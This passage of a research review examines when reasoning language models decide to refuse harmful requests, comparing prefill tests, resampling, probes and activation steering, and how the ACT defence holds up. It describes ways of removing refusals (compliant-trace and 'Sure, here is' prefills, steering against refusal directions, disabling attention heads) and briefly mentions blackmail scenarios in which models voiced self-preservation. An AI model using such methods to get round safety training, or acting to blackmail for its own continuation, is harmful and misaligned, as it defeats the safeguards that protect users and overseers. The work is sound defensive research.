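In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out a limitation of exchanging states. A token's state combines what the model worked out at that token with what it carried over from earlier ones, and replacing the state removes both. So after training language models on invented facts about films and actors, they switched the trained weights on and off token by token. They found that the training mattered in two places, the first actor's name and the last token before the answer. For some models and sentences, either place alone was enough. When the training was active everywhere except those two places, the models recalled almost nothing.

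The same method suits ACT because its added parameters are separate from the original ones and easy to disable. The ACT model would read the request and the compliant trace with the added parameters enabled. The experimenter would then disable them from the closing tag onward (in GPT-OSS, from the end marker of the reasoning message), so that the undefended model would generate the response.

If the model still refuses, the refusal was already present in the states of earlier tokens, and the trained weights did not need to reassess anything at the closing tag. The refusal may have formed before the reasoning or while the model was processing the trace. In the exchange of weights, the undefended model processes the trace, so that experiment can distinguish the two cases. If the model refuses in both experiments, the states from before the reasoning were enough. If it refuses only when the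 ACT model processes the trace, something in the trace contributed, possibly the harmful content of a drafted answer.

If the model complies, refusing requires the trained weights at the end, either to assess the request again or to use a decision stored earlier. Reversing the experiment, with the added parameters disabled until the closing tag and active after it, would show which. If the model then refused, a fresh assessment would be sufficient, because the trained weights had stored nothing earlier. If it complied again, refusing would require the trained weights both before and after the tag, most likely to store the decision and then to act on it.

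## Checking against the model's own reasoning

The prefill test bypasses the process by which a model arrives at its own reasoning. In ordinary use, a model's chance of refusing request $x$ is

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid x, r),$$

where the sum runs over every trace $r$ that it could write. The prefill test measures the last factor for one trace that the experimenter chose. Resampling covers both factors: the model writes several traces for the same request, and the experimenter samples several responses after each one. It also avoids the weak and unstable effects that Macar and colleagues found with inserted edits.

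### Five traces and five responses to each

Yamaguchi and colleagues used resampling to test whether reasoning models decide to refuse before they reason. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five test sets, and added 500 more borderline ones for this experiment because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the others. Four models wrote five traces for each request and five responses after each trace. A judge gave every response a StrongREJECT score from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

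Let $u_i$ be the scores of all the responses to request $i$, and $u_{ij}$ the scores of those that followed trace $j$. With $\mathrm{sd}$ for the standard deviation, $N$ requests and $K_i$ traces for request $i$, the two quantities they compared are

$$S_{\text{request}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathrm{sd}(u_i), \qquad S_{\text{trace}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{j}\mathrm{sd}(u_{ij})\right).$$

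The first is the average spread when only the request is fixed, and the second is the average when the trace is fixed too.

In the paper's example, a request has two traces. Every response after one trace scores 0, and every response after the other scores 1. The spread after each trace is 0, but the pooled spread is 0.5 because half of the scores are 0 and half are 1. All of the variation comes from which trace the model wrote. If each trace had led to refusals and compliance equally often, the spread after each trace would also be 0.5, and the choice of trace would make no difference.

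| Model | Mean score | Spread, same request | Spread, same request and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace halved the spread in the two distilled DeepSeek models, reduced it by 38% in Qwen3-8B and almost eliminated it in GPT-OSS-20B. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that these models do not make all their refusal decisions before they reason.

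Part of the drop comes from the smaller samples, though. If one response out of 25 complies for reasons unrelated to its trace, the pooled spread is 0.196. Four of the traces have a spread of 0 and the fifth has 0.4, so the average is 0.08, a 59% drop even though the trace had no effect. When every response to a request is a coin flip, the same artefact is only about 12%. An experimenter can correct for it by shuffling the 25 responses among the five traces and recalculating, because only a drop beyond the shuffled one can come from the traces.

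This artefact is too small to explain the 93% drop in GPT-OSS-20B. Every model also had a group of requests on which different traces led to opposite outcomes, but the responses after any one trace nearly all agreed. The artefact can't explain this pattern either. If the responses were coin flips, the chance of five traces each producing five matching responses would be about one in a million.

Such requests are a minority for GPT-OSS-20B. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32, just over 1% of the total, with a pooled spread of 0.43 or more and almost no spread within traces. Because the average spread was 0.045, such requests can make up at most about 10%. On most requests, the model reached much the same outcome whichever trace it wrote. As they point out, this doesn't prove that the model decided early, since a model could decide during its reasoning and reach the same conclusion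 every time.

### Resampling from each sentence

To find where in the reasoning the outcome is settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues drew 32 of these trace-dependent requests for each of two models. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model finish the reasoning and respond ten times from each cut. The more the ten outcomes differ, the less the reasoning up to that point determines the outcome.

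In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation fell sharply over the first few sentences, often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually over the whole trace. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the contrast may not come from distillation. But as the paper suggests, a model that learns by imitating another's traces might well learn to write text that looks like deliberation without using it to decide.

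The opening sentences support that suggestion. The distilled Llama model wrote two openings for one request about identity theft that restated the request in almost the same words and differed mainly in whose question it seemed to be. When the opening presented it as another person's question, the model refused every time, for an average score of 0.00. With the other opening, the average was 0.98. In the distilled Qwen model, which had learned from the same teacher, the same openings gave averages of 0.13 and 1.00, respectively.

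Neither opening contains any argument about harm. On requests like this one, the distilled model's outcome does depend on its chain of thought, but the deciding sentence involves hardly any reasoning. It is closer to a random choice, and the rest of the trace follows it.

This suggests a control for the prefill test. A full compliant trace also replaces the model's opening sentence, and that change alone may affect the outcome. The experimenter can insert only the first sentence of each compliant trace and let the model continue. If compliance rises as much as it does with the full trace, the argument in the rest of the trace probably adds little.

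### How soon the responses agree

Ri and colleagues came to a more sceptical view of reasoning, partly because responses sampled after only part of a trace disagreed so little. They used eight traces per request from each of Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. If $q_{m,B}$ is the share of refusals among the eight responses after the first $B$ per cent of trace $m$, their measure of disagreement, the continuation variance, is

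$$\text{Continuation variance}(B) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[4\,q_{m,B}\,(1-q_{m,B})\right].$$

Coin flips would average 0.875 rather than the maximum of 1, because eight flips often don't split evenly. The measured value was already below 0.2 in all four models at the 20% cut. Ri and colleagues conclude that the first part of the thinking sets a course and the rest mostly follows it.

An average below 0.2 could mean that every request is nearly settled, but it would also result if 77% of requests were completely settled and the other 23% were still coin flips.

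The measure also compares only responses from the same cut. If a model always complied after 20% of a trace and always refused after the full trace, it would score 0 at both points, even though the later reasoning had reversed the outcome. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which studies an agent choosing which way to move, avoids this problem by defining the agent as committed at the earliest cut after which its preferred action never changes. For refusals, the equivalent is the earliest cut after which the majority outcome stays the same.

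Ri and colleagues did compare successive points in another experiment, which looked for places where a model's reasoning seemed to switch between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. They took 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests and sampled four traces for each. Three commercial models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the traces, depending on the model, switched at least once. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 responses from the text before it and 100 from the text after it.

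The outcome counted as locked if at least 95% of the responses before the switch already agreed. About 74% of the switches came when the outcome was locked, so what looked like deliberation in the text came after the question was settled. Between 71% and 92% of switches made no statistically significant difference to the refusal rate. When a switch did make a difference, it nearly always moved the refusal rate in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation occurs but is rare.

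These percentages probably understate the text's influence a little. With 100 responses on each side, a refusal rate of 50% has to move by about 14 points before the change is significant, and smaller effects count as no effect. The labels are also imprecise, since all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences. And a locked outcome shows only that the outcome was settled before the switch, possibly by the earlier sentences.

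### Thinking on and off

If reasoning seldom changes the outcome, switching it off should make little difference. Ri and colleagues' comparison fits this, since the majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Each model's changes were mostly in one direction. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model became both safer and more helpful. Making the models reason beyond their natural stopping point changed little.

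*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, also found a small difference. Qwen3-32B complied at least partly with 38% of 200 harmful prompts when it reasoned and 35.5% when it did not. The distilled DeepSeek models are an exception. Chen and colleagues found that these models lost much of their safety when they reasoned. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, there is no record of the models receiving safety training of their own, so they may never have learned to refuse after a chain of thought.

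A model's refusal may depend on its reasoning even if the model also refuses without reasoning. It may refuse immediately when it can't reason, and when it can, follow reasoning that happens to reach the same conclusion. Testing whether the response depends on the reasoning requires changing the reasoning.

### Why both results can be true

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the trace affects the outcome, and Ri and colleagues found that most reasoning carries out what the model was already going to do. These results sound contradictory, but they concern different parts of the same variance. If $q_m$ is the refusal rate after trace $m$ and $\bar{q}$ is the average over all traces for one request, then

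$$\bar{q}(1-\bar{q}) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[q_m(1-q_m)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_m(q_m).$$

The left side is the total variance of a refuse-or-comply outcome. On the right, the first term is disagreement between responses to the same trace, and the second is disagreement between traces. Continuation variance is four times the first term. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the total with the first term, using standard deviations, so they were looking for the second term.

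A hypothetical model that decides to refuse before it reasons, and refuses after every trace, has a continuation variance of 0. So does a model that writes a refusing trace half the time and a compliant trace the other half, and always acts on the trace's conclusion. The total variance is 0 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. Low variance after a partial trace is therefore equally consistent with a model that decides before it reasons and one that decides at the start of its trace and keeps to that decision.

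Ri and colleagues could calculate the second term from their data because they sampled eight traces per request. But they base their argument for an early decision on a probe that predicts the outcome from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning.

The model computes the same states at the assistant-turn boundary each time it reads the same request, apart from tiny numerical differences. So when some traces for a request end in refusal and others in compliance, the difference must come from random token sampling after that point, not from a decision stored at the boundary. For these requests, the boundary states determine at most how likely the model is to refuse.

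A trace can also control the response by passing on a decision it didn't produce. Yang and colleagues stopped a distilled model from refusing by steering its internal states while it wrote its reasoning. When they removed the steering but kept the trace, 48% of the effect remained.

The two studies also used different requests. Ri and colleagues used difficult jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful, and averaged over all of them. Yamaguchi and colleagues used mostly undisguised requests, and chose the 32 in their sentence-level experiment because the trace was known to affect the outcome. Their results suggest that the request determines most outcomes, while the rest depend on the trace.

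*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found a similar division. Models consistently refused most harmful prompts, but for 12% to 24% of prompts the outcome changed at least once across five random seeds at a temperature of 1. Even when the models always picked the most probable token, 5% to 12% changed, partly because of numerical differences and mistakes by the judge. An experimenter who resamples should measure how often such flips occur before attributing any to the reasoning.

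### Do borderline requests depend more on reasoning?

Studies of factual and mathematical questions suggest that written reasoning matters more when a task is hard for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, removed everything after that step and had the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined its answer.

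Gemma 2 9B, a chat model prompted to reason step by step, ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its accuracy without interference was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively. The types of alteration also varied between the sets, but difficulty had a much larger effect. The same alteration, changing numbers, led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on the school problems and 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic. The gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard is less certain, because human readers who checked a random sample found a rate of 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the automatic labels gave 44%.

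The pattern was much weaker in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with rates of 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu attribute this to a self-checking habit the model acquired through reinforcement learning. But Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the distilled models as having had no reinforcement learning, so if the habit is real, the model probably learned it from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar effect of difficulty in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They interrupted the models' reasoning at successive points and made them answer immediately. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, even the earliest answers usually matched the final one. On graduate-level science questions, the early answers at first matched about as often as guesses would, then more often as the reasoning went on.

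*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that even on hard benchmarks, models wrote 32% to 67% of their reasoning after their answer had stopped changing. Model size, as well as difficulty, affects when a model settles on its answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tests whether a 7-billion-parameter distilled model's answers to MMLU questions can be predicted from its internal states. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the predictions were right 29.4% of the time, hardly better than the 26.7% from always guessing the most common letter. This fits the finding by Boppana and colleagues that smaller models settle on their answers later.

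By analogy, a model should depend on its reasoning most for requests it finds hard to classify. The examples Yamaguchi and colleagues print are consistent with this. The GPT-OSS-20B examples are debatable requests, such as a post arguing for a ban on surrogacy, and that model has extensive safety training. The distilled Llama examples include plainly harmful requests, which may be hard to classify for a model that never learned a clear boundary. But there are only three examples for each model, and none of the studies of difficulty tested refusals.

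One weakness of the analogy is that a hard mathematics problem needs intermediate results, which the model holds in its written steps, while a borderline request may need none. The model may instead be about equally inclined to refuse or comply, so that any small difference in wording decides the outcome. The outcome would still depend on the trace, but the model wouldn't be working anything out. The identical-looking openings that led to opposite outcomes seem closer to this case than to the mathematics problem.

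An experimenter could test this directly by measuring each request's refusal rate with an empty thinking block. Requests near 50% are borderline for that model. If traces disagree most on these requests, and the disagreement builds gradually over sentences that discuss harm, the model is probably using its reasoning to decide. If the disagreement comes from the opening sentence instead, the trace is probably only slightly shifting a decision that was already close.

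### Combining resampling with the prefill test

Resampling can use the same requests as the prefill test. For each request, the defended model generates, say, 20 traces and then five responses from each trace. For 100 requests, that comes to 2,000 traces and 10,000 responses. The experimenter then inserts the undefended model's compliant trace and compares the results request by request.

| Outcomes after the model's own traces | Outcome after the inserted compliant trace | Likely interpretation |
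|---|---|---|
| Nearly always refuses | Refuses | The refusal does not need refusing reasoning |
| Nearly always refuses | Complies | The request reliably produces refusing reasoning, and the response follows whatever reasoning is there |
| Refuses after some traces, complies after others | Refuses | The inserted trace lacks something that the model's own compliant traces have, or its unfamiliar style causes the refusal |
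| Refuses after some traces, complies after others | Complies | The response follows the reasoning, whoever wrote it |

Sorting requests this way prevents a misleading average. If a defended model follows inserted reasoning on every borderline request and ignores it on every clear one, it could have an overall compliance rate of 50%, which would describe neither group.

The most useful comparison is between the inserted traces and compliant traces that the defended model wrote itself. If the model refuses after both, the foreign origin of the inserted text can't be the reason. However, a well-defended model may write very few compliant traces. Finding none in 20 attempts is still consistent with a true rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level, so drawing more samples for a handful of requests is worthwhile.

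When that fails, the experimenter can build a compliant trace sentence by sentence, using the method Macar and colleagues used for single sentences. The model proposes ten versions of its next sentence, and the experimenter keeps the one that leans most towards complying. Each sentence is something the model could plausibly have written at that point, and the trace fits together better than inserted text. But the whole trace may still be extremely unlikely. If the model would have chosen each of 15 sentences one time in ten, it would write that sequence once in $10^{15}$ attempts.

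Resampling can remove reasoning as well as add it. If the experimenter deletes the sentence in which a model recognises harm, the model may make the same point again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stopped coming back. They called the number of attempts this took the sentence's resilience. In their blackmail scenarios, statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected what the model did. Statements of a plan took more attempts to remove, and removing them changed the model's behaviour more.

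In a refusal test, the experimenter would take the defended model's own trace and remove every statement that the request is harmful. If the model still refused, its refusal would not depend on having written such a statement. This avoids adding text the model didn't write, but it is a milder challenge than the prefill test because the edited trace leaves out the harm without including an argument for complying.

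Resampling would also help explain the open-prefill result on Qwen3-8B, where the ACT version continued the compliant reasoning for an average of 342 tokens before turning to refusal. The experimenter could cut each continuation after every sentence and sample ten completions from each cut. If nearly all the completions end in refusal from the first cut onwards, the model was going to refuse all along, and the added reasoning only delayed it. If the refusal rate starts low and rises gradually, the added reasoning contributes to the decision. A sudden rise at one sentence would show what set off the refusal, such as the start of a draft answer.

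The experimenter should collect one set of completions in which the model continues reasoning from the cut, and another in which the experimenter closes the thinking block there so that the model has to respond immediately. If an ACT model refuses at every cut when the block is closed, but keeps planning to help whenever it is left open, its refusal would take effect only when it addresses the user.

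## Checking inside the model with probes and steering

With prefilling and resampling, researchers change a model's text and record how the model responds. If the model is open-weight, they can also work with its internal states. They can use a probe to predict from those states whether the model will refuse, and use steering to alter the states and see whether the outcome changes.

### Predicting the outcome from the first thinking token

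Ri and colleagues applied a probe to the model's internal state at the first thinking token, and it predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. To check whether the token's text revealed the outcome, they trained a second probe on the text alone. With harmful and harmless requests pooled, the text probe had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.90 to 0.97 for the internal-state probe.

The pooled figures overstate how well the probe predicts refusal, because it can score well just by distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The range of 0.84 to 0.95 is more informative, since it apparently comes from testing the two kinds of request separately. Even then, the probe may detect something that merely accompanies refusal. The harmful set combined 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak with 500 from Fortress. If a model refuses requests from one collection more often than the other,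 the probe can predict some of the refusals just by detecting which collection a request came from.

When Ri and colleagues turned the probe's output into yes-or-no predictions, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliance) was 76% to 88%. The probe was wrong on a fair number of requests, and the reasoning may have affected whether the model refused some of those.

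Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 points along the request. Predictions were weak for most of the request and improved sharply near the end. They say they left out the template text, so the improvement seems to begin in the last words of the request, before the assistant-turn boundary.

Safety training can weaken this early signal. Two methods that trained on traces from other models lowered the probe's AUROC by about 0.11, while two that trained on the model's own traces hardly changed it. BCT also trains on the model's own traces, so BCT models probably keep a readable early signal, yet most of them complied after a compliant trace. Training the same probe on the ACT and BCT versions of one model would take little compute. If the probe predicted refusals equally well in both, this signal could not explain why only the ACT version kept refusing.

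### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, tracked a refusal signal through the whole chain of thought. Their probe computes

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \mathbf{h}_j) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{h}_j + b),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_j$ is the last-layer state at token $j$, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on 256 examples, using harmful instructions that ended in refusals and ordinary requests that ended in answers.

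In several models with weak safety training, the score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then fell abruptly at the last few tokens, which close the thinking block. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, including Qwen3's thinking models, had little or no cliff, and their scores sometimes rose at the end. Cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

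A closed prefill ends with the same closing tokens, so the cliff occurs where the model would recompute its decision. Yin and colleagues looked for the cliff's cause in the attention heads, the parallel units within each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They passed each head's output through the probe separately and found a few heads that strongly lowered the score. When they switched off about 3% of the heads, the share of harmful responses fell below 10%. Before that, the share was about 32% for two distilled DeepSeek models on one of the test sets.

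This is causal evidence that information arriving at the closing tokens can make a model more likely to comply. However, some of the improvement may come from damage to the model. Yin and colleagues kept the number of heads small because removing many can make the text incoherent, and incoherent text is not harmful. Testing the altered models on harmless requests would help rule out such damage.

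The probe could also have learned to detect harm instead of refusal, because every refused example was harmful and every answered one was harmless. The plateau in its score would then mean only that the model recognises the request as harmful while it reasons, whether or not it is going to refuse.

Ri and colleagues found a different pattern because they compared traces that ended in refusal with traces that ended in compliance. Their measure of how far apart the two groups are at position $t$ is

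$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_R(t) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_C(t) \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)},$$

the squared distance between the average states of the refusing group, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_R$, and the complying group, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_C$, divided by the spread within the groups. It was high at the start of the reasoning, low in the middle and high again at the end.

The two results are compatible if models recognise harm in the middle of both kinds of trace and the groups separate only as the reasoning ends. But the dip in $J$ may instead come from differences in wording. Chains of thought tend to open and close with stock words and differ most in between, so the spread within each group is probably largest in the middle, which would lower $J$ even if the signal were just as strong there.

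### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A probe can succeed by reading information that the model does not use. If a model usually refuses requests about weapons, for example, a probe that detects the topic will predict refusals even if the model does not use that part of its state.

Harmfulness is the feature most easily mistaken for a decision to refuse. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tried to observe the two separately in Gemma 3 27B, a chat model without a thinking block. They gave it 20 unsafe medical requests, such as one to fabricate trial data, and 20 harmless medical questions. The model refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with the other six.

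One experiment used a language model trained to describe internal states in words instead of a probe. Its training rewards descriptions that let a second model reconstruct the original state. A judge then labelled the description at each token as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

While the model was processing the request, safety concerns appeared in the descriptions for 11 of the 14 requests it refused and for none of the harmless questions. They also appeared for the six unsafe requests it answered, so the model could register a request as unsafe and still comply.

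Hauke and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the model commits to refusing only once it starts to answer. Refusal language appeared during reading for 5 of the 14 refused requests and, judging by the reported p-value of 0.26, for none of the six others. An early decision would produce a difference in that direction, but with groups this small, the difference would have been significant only if at least 8 of the 14 had shown refusal language. Refusal language appears in all 14 cases during the answer, which is unsurprising because the model is by then processing its own words of refusal. The paper also acknowledges that the descriptions may contain the describing model's own knowledge or guesses.

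### Steering with and without the reasoning

Yang and colleagues steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 harmful instructions that it normally refused. They used Arditi and colleagues' method to compute two refusal directions, one from the last token of the instruction template and the other from the end of the thinking block. They then pushed the model away from refusal while keeping, removing or regenerating its chain of thought.

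| Source of the steering direction | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Original, refusing | 0% |
| End of instruction | Original, refusing | 39% |
| End of thinking | Original, refusing | 43% |
| End of instruction | None | 70% |
| End of instruction | Regenerated under steering | 94% |
| No steering | Regenerated under steering | 48% |

The trace and the steering affected compliance about equally. Steering added 39 points to compliance with the refusing trace in place and 46 points with the regenerated one. Replacing the trace added 48 points without steering and 55 points with it. Neither effect depended much on the other. Small differences in the table mean little because the steering results varied by layer and the table appears to report the best ones.

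The last row is a compliant-trace test. The model received a trace it had written under steering, without any further steering, and complied with 48 of the 100 requests (95% interval 38% to 58%). It refused the other 52, but this rate is not comparable with the ACT models' 98%, because these were plain requests that the model refused by default. Yang and colleagues note that the steered traces tended to leave out ethical considerations, but they did not check every trace, so some may not have been compliant.

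This experiment also suggests another way to get compliant traces for cautious models such as GPT-OSS-20B. Steering the undefended model while it reasons could make the same network write compliant traces for requests it normally refuses. These traces would need checking, since strong steering can make text incoherent.

The steering results provide little evidence about where the model decides. Yang and colleagues took each direction from one token position but added it at every position, which changed how the model represented the request, the trace and the response. "End of instruction" therefore describes only where they measured the direction. They conclude that refusal is encoded in both the chain of thought and the template tokens. The trace swap supports the first claim, but testing the second would have required steering at the template tokens alone. Steering also provides little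 evidence about when the model decides. Yamaguchi and colleagues raised compliance by removing a "caution" direction during the reasoning, which shows that compliance can be controlled at that stage, but not that it can be controlled only then.

### The direction that ACT adds

Shah and colleagues looked for ACT's refusals in the change that training had made at the boundary. For each layer $\ell$, they subtracted the undefended model's states from the ACT model's at the boundary tokens, averaged over the training jailbreaks, and scaled the result to length one:

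$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{ACT}}[\ell] = \mathrm{normalize}\left(\mathbb{E}_i\left[h_{\text{ACT}}[\ell, t_i] - h_{\text{base}}[\ell, t_i]\right]\right).$$

They then added $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{ACT}}$ to the undefended model's later-layer states, or subtracted it from the ACT model's. If the direction captures what ACT learned, adding it should produce refusals and subtracting it should remove them. The table gives refusal rates as percentages. Values of $\alpha$ are not comparable between models because the models' internal states differ in scale.

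| Model | Strength | Undefended, direction added: jailbreaks | ACT, direction subtracted: jailbreaks | Undefended, direction added: harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 61.2 | 58.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 56.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 10 | 72.4 | 5.1 | 35.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 10 | 33.7 | 98.0 | 5.1 |
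| GPT-OSS-20B | 400 | 53.2 | – | – |

Steering at strength 10 almost completely reversed the behaviour of the two Qwen3-8B models. Without steering, the undefended model refused 1% of the jailbreaks and the ACT model refused 96%. Shah and colleagues read a sample of the steered ACT model's responses and confirmed that they were harmful answers. However, with the direction added, the undefended model also refused 21% of harmless requests.

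Qwen3-1.7B also reversed, but it falsely refused more than half of the harmless requests. The results for the other three models are partial. Many of Phi-4-reasoning's responses were empty, which makes its percentages unreliable. Subtracting the direction had no effect on Gemma's defence, and GPT-OSS-20B's output broke down in two of the three conditions. The paper's abstract describes a single direction that controls refusal with minimal effect on harmless inputs, which somewhat overstates the result for Qwen3-8B and doesn't fit the other four models.

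With the vector added at strength 5, Qwen3-8B refused 61% of the jailbreaks and none of the harmless requests. The researchers used the same vector for every request, so the model must have distinguished the two kinds by itself, and the vector made it more likely to act on the difference. This would fit a model that had partly recognised the harm behind the disguise all along. But the harmless requests were apparently plain instructions, so the model may have been reacting to the disguise rather than the harm.

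The results for Qwen3-1.7B at strength 10 were less neat. Subtracting the direction removed nearly all the ACT model's refusals, but adding it to the undefended model produced hardly any. Subtraction may therefore disrupt the defence without exactly reversing what ACT did. Shah and colleagues do not report a control using a random vector of the same length, which would be useful because any large enough change might break a defence.

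The steering experiment shows, at least on the Qwen models, that what ACT changes at the boundary is relevant to refusal, but it doesn't show that the response gets its refusal from there. The paper measures the direction at the boundary but doesn't specify the tokens at which it was applied, and it leaves open which positions ACT's defence depends on. If the steering was applied at every token, subtracting the direction could cancel a refusal computed at the closing tag just as well as one stored at the boundary, since ACT may well cause a similar shift in both places.

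### A compliant opening in models without reasoning

Kwon compared interventions at different positions in small chat models without a thinking block. The attack, prefilling the response with "Sure, here is", cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

A probe at the last token of the prompt gave these harmful requests an average harm score of 0.975 when the model complied after the prefill and 0.966 when it refused under normal conditions. Harmless requests scored 0.055. The prefill comes after that token, so it could not have changed the score. With the prefill, the model complied even though it had a strong representation of harm before its response.

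Kwon then added the harm direction at different positions to see where it would bring refusals back:

| Where the harm direction was added | Refusal after the prefill |
|---|---|
| First token of the response only | 9% |
| First half of the response | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole response | 41% |

Here the response includes the inserted words and the 18 tokens after them. Adding the direction to the prompt had no effect, perhaps because the harm signal there was already strong. Kwon got better results by measuring the difference between the model's early response states with and without the prefill, and adding it during the first half of attacked responses. Refusals rose to 74% on new requests, while a random vector of the same size restored no refusals.

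In another experiment, Kwon stopped the first few response tokens from attending to the inserted words. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other tokens. Blocking the same attention in a base model without safety training reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. The prefill therefore seems to work mostly because language models ordinarily tend to continue the text they have, not because it switches off a safety mechanism. This plausibly explains why BCT models follow compliant traces too.

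Kwon's comparison of positions may also help explain the false refusals in the ACT steering experiment. Adding the harm direction only in the response made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests, and adding it everywhere raised that to 40%. Steering at the request's tokens apparently makes the model represent a harmless request as harmful. If Shah and colleagues steered at every token, some of Qwen3-8B's 21% false refusals may have the same cause.

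### One word early in the reasoning

In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) steered reasoning models by adding a learned direction once, at the third token of the thinking block. They learned the direction from 170 pairs of safe and unsafe traces, each pair written for the same request. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, steering raised the share of outputs with both safe reasoning and a safe answer from 29% to 82% on 273 harmful requests. They used a separate classifier to determine when to steer, which kept refusals of harmless requests at about 5%.

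In their results, probe accuracy was also a poor guide to where to intervene. Between the third and the fifth token, the AUROC of a probe for unsafe outputs rose from 0.71 to 0.75, while the gain from adding the same vector fell from 49 percentage points to 27. From the seventh token to the ninth, the gain was only 8 to 12 points.

To find out how such a small edit could have so large an effect, Zhang and colleagues separated the change in the internal state from the change in the text:

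| Intervention | Change in safe outputs |
|---|---|
| Steer at the third token and let the model continue | +50.7 points |
| No steering, but insert the next word that steering would have produced | +49.6 points |
| Steer, but force the original next word | −0.2 points |

The edit had nearly all of its effect by changing one word. The distilled model usually begins its reasoning with "Okay, so I", and in 94% of cases the edit changed "I" to "the". After "I", the model probably continues as though the question were its own, and after "the", as though it were considering a user's request. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a pair of openings in the same model that differed in much the same way.

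The same mechanism may not exist in models with more safety training. Qwen3-8B already responded safely to about four in five requests. An edit at the first token raised that share by 6 points, and an edit at the fifth token lowered it by 5. Those figures come from a single run.

### Stored and recomputed decisions

REACT's safety gain would disappear in the compliant-prefill test, because it depends on the words the model writes next, and the test fixes those words. ACT still produces refusals in the test, so it must do more than make the start of the reasoning safer.

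Kwon's results suggest that the decision to refuse is made at the start of the response, because only changes there brought refusals back. The refusal cliff also supports this, since a reasoning model's leaning can change at the closing tokens after hundreds of tokens of reasoning. ACT probably did more than strengthen the harm signal at the boundary, because the ACT version of Qwen3-8B withstood a response prefill, which had defeated Kwon's models.

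ACT could have achieved this by making the model store something closer to a decision than to a recognition of harm, or by making it better at acting on that recognition when it starts to respond. The early probe signal fits either account, as well as a mixture in which the model stores its assessment of the request at the boundary and turns it into a refusal only when it addresses the user. The mixture seems the most likely, since it would also explain why the ACT model refused much sooner after a closed prefill than after an open one. But the evidence comes from different models, and most of it from models without ACT.

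Steering at chosen token positions would help settle this, and it is simpler than swapping internal states between models. The experimenter would insert a compliant trace into the ACT version of Qwen3-8B, the model with the cleanest direction. In one run, they would subtract the ACT direction only at the six boundary tokens, and in another, only at the closing tag and the tokens after it.

| Subtracted at the boundary only | Subtracted from the closing tag onwards only | Likely interpretation |
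|---|---|---|
| Complies | Refuses | The boundary states are needed, and the response does not use this direction |
| Complies | Complies | The model stores something at the boundary and uses it when it responds |
| Refuses | Complies | The model works out the refusal at the end, or reads it from tokens other than the boundary |
| Refuses | Refuses | Either place is enough alone, or the direction captures only part of the defence |

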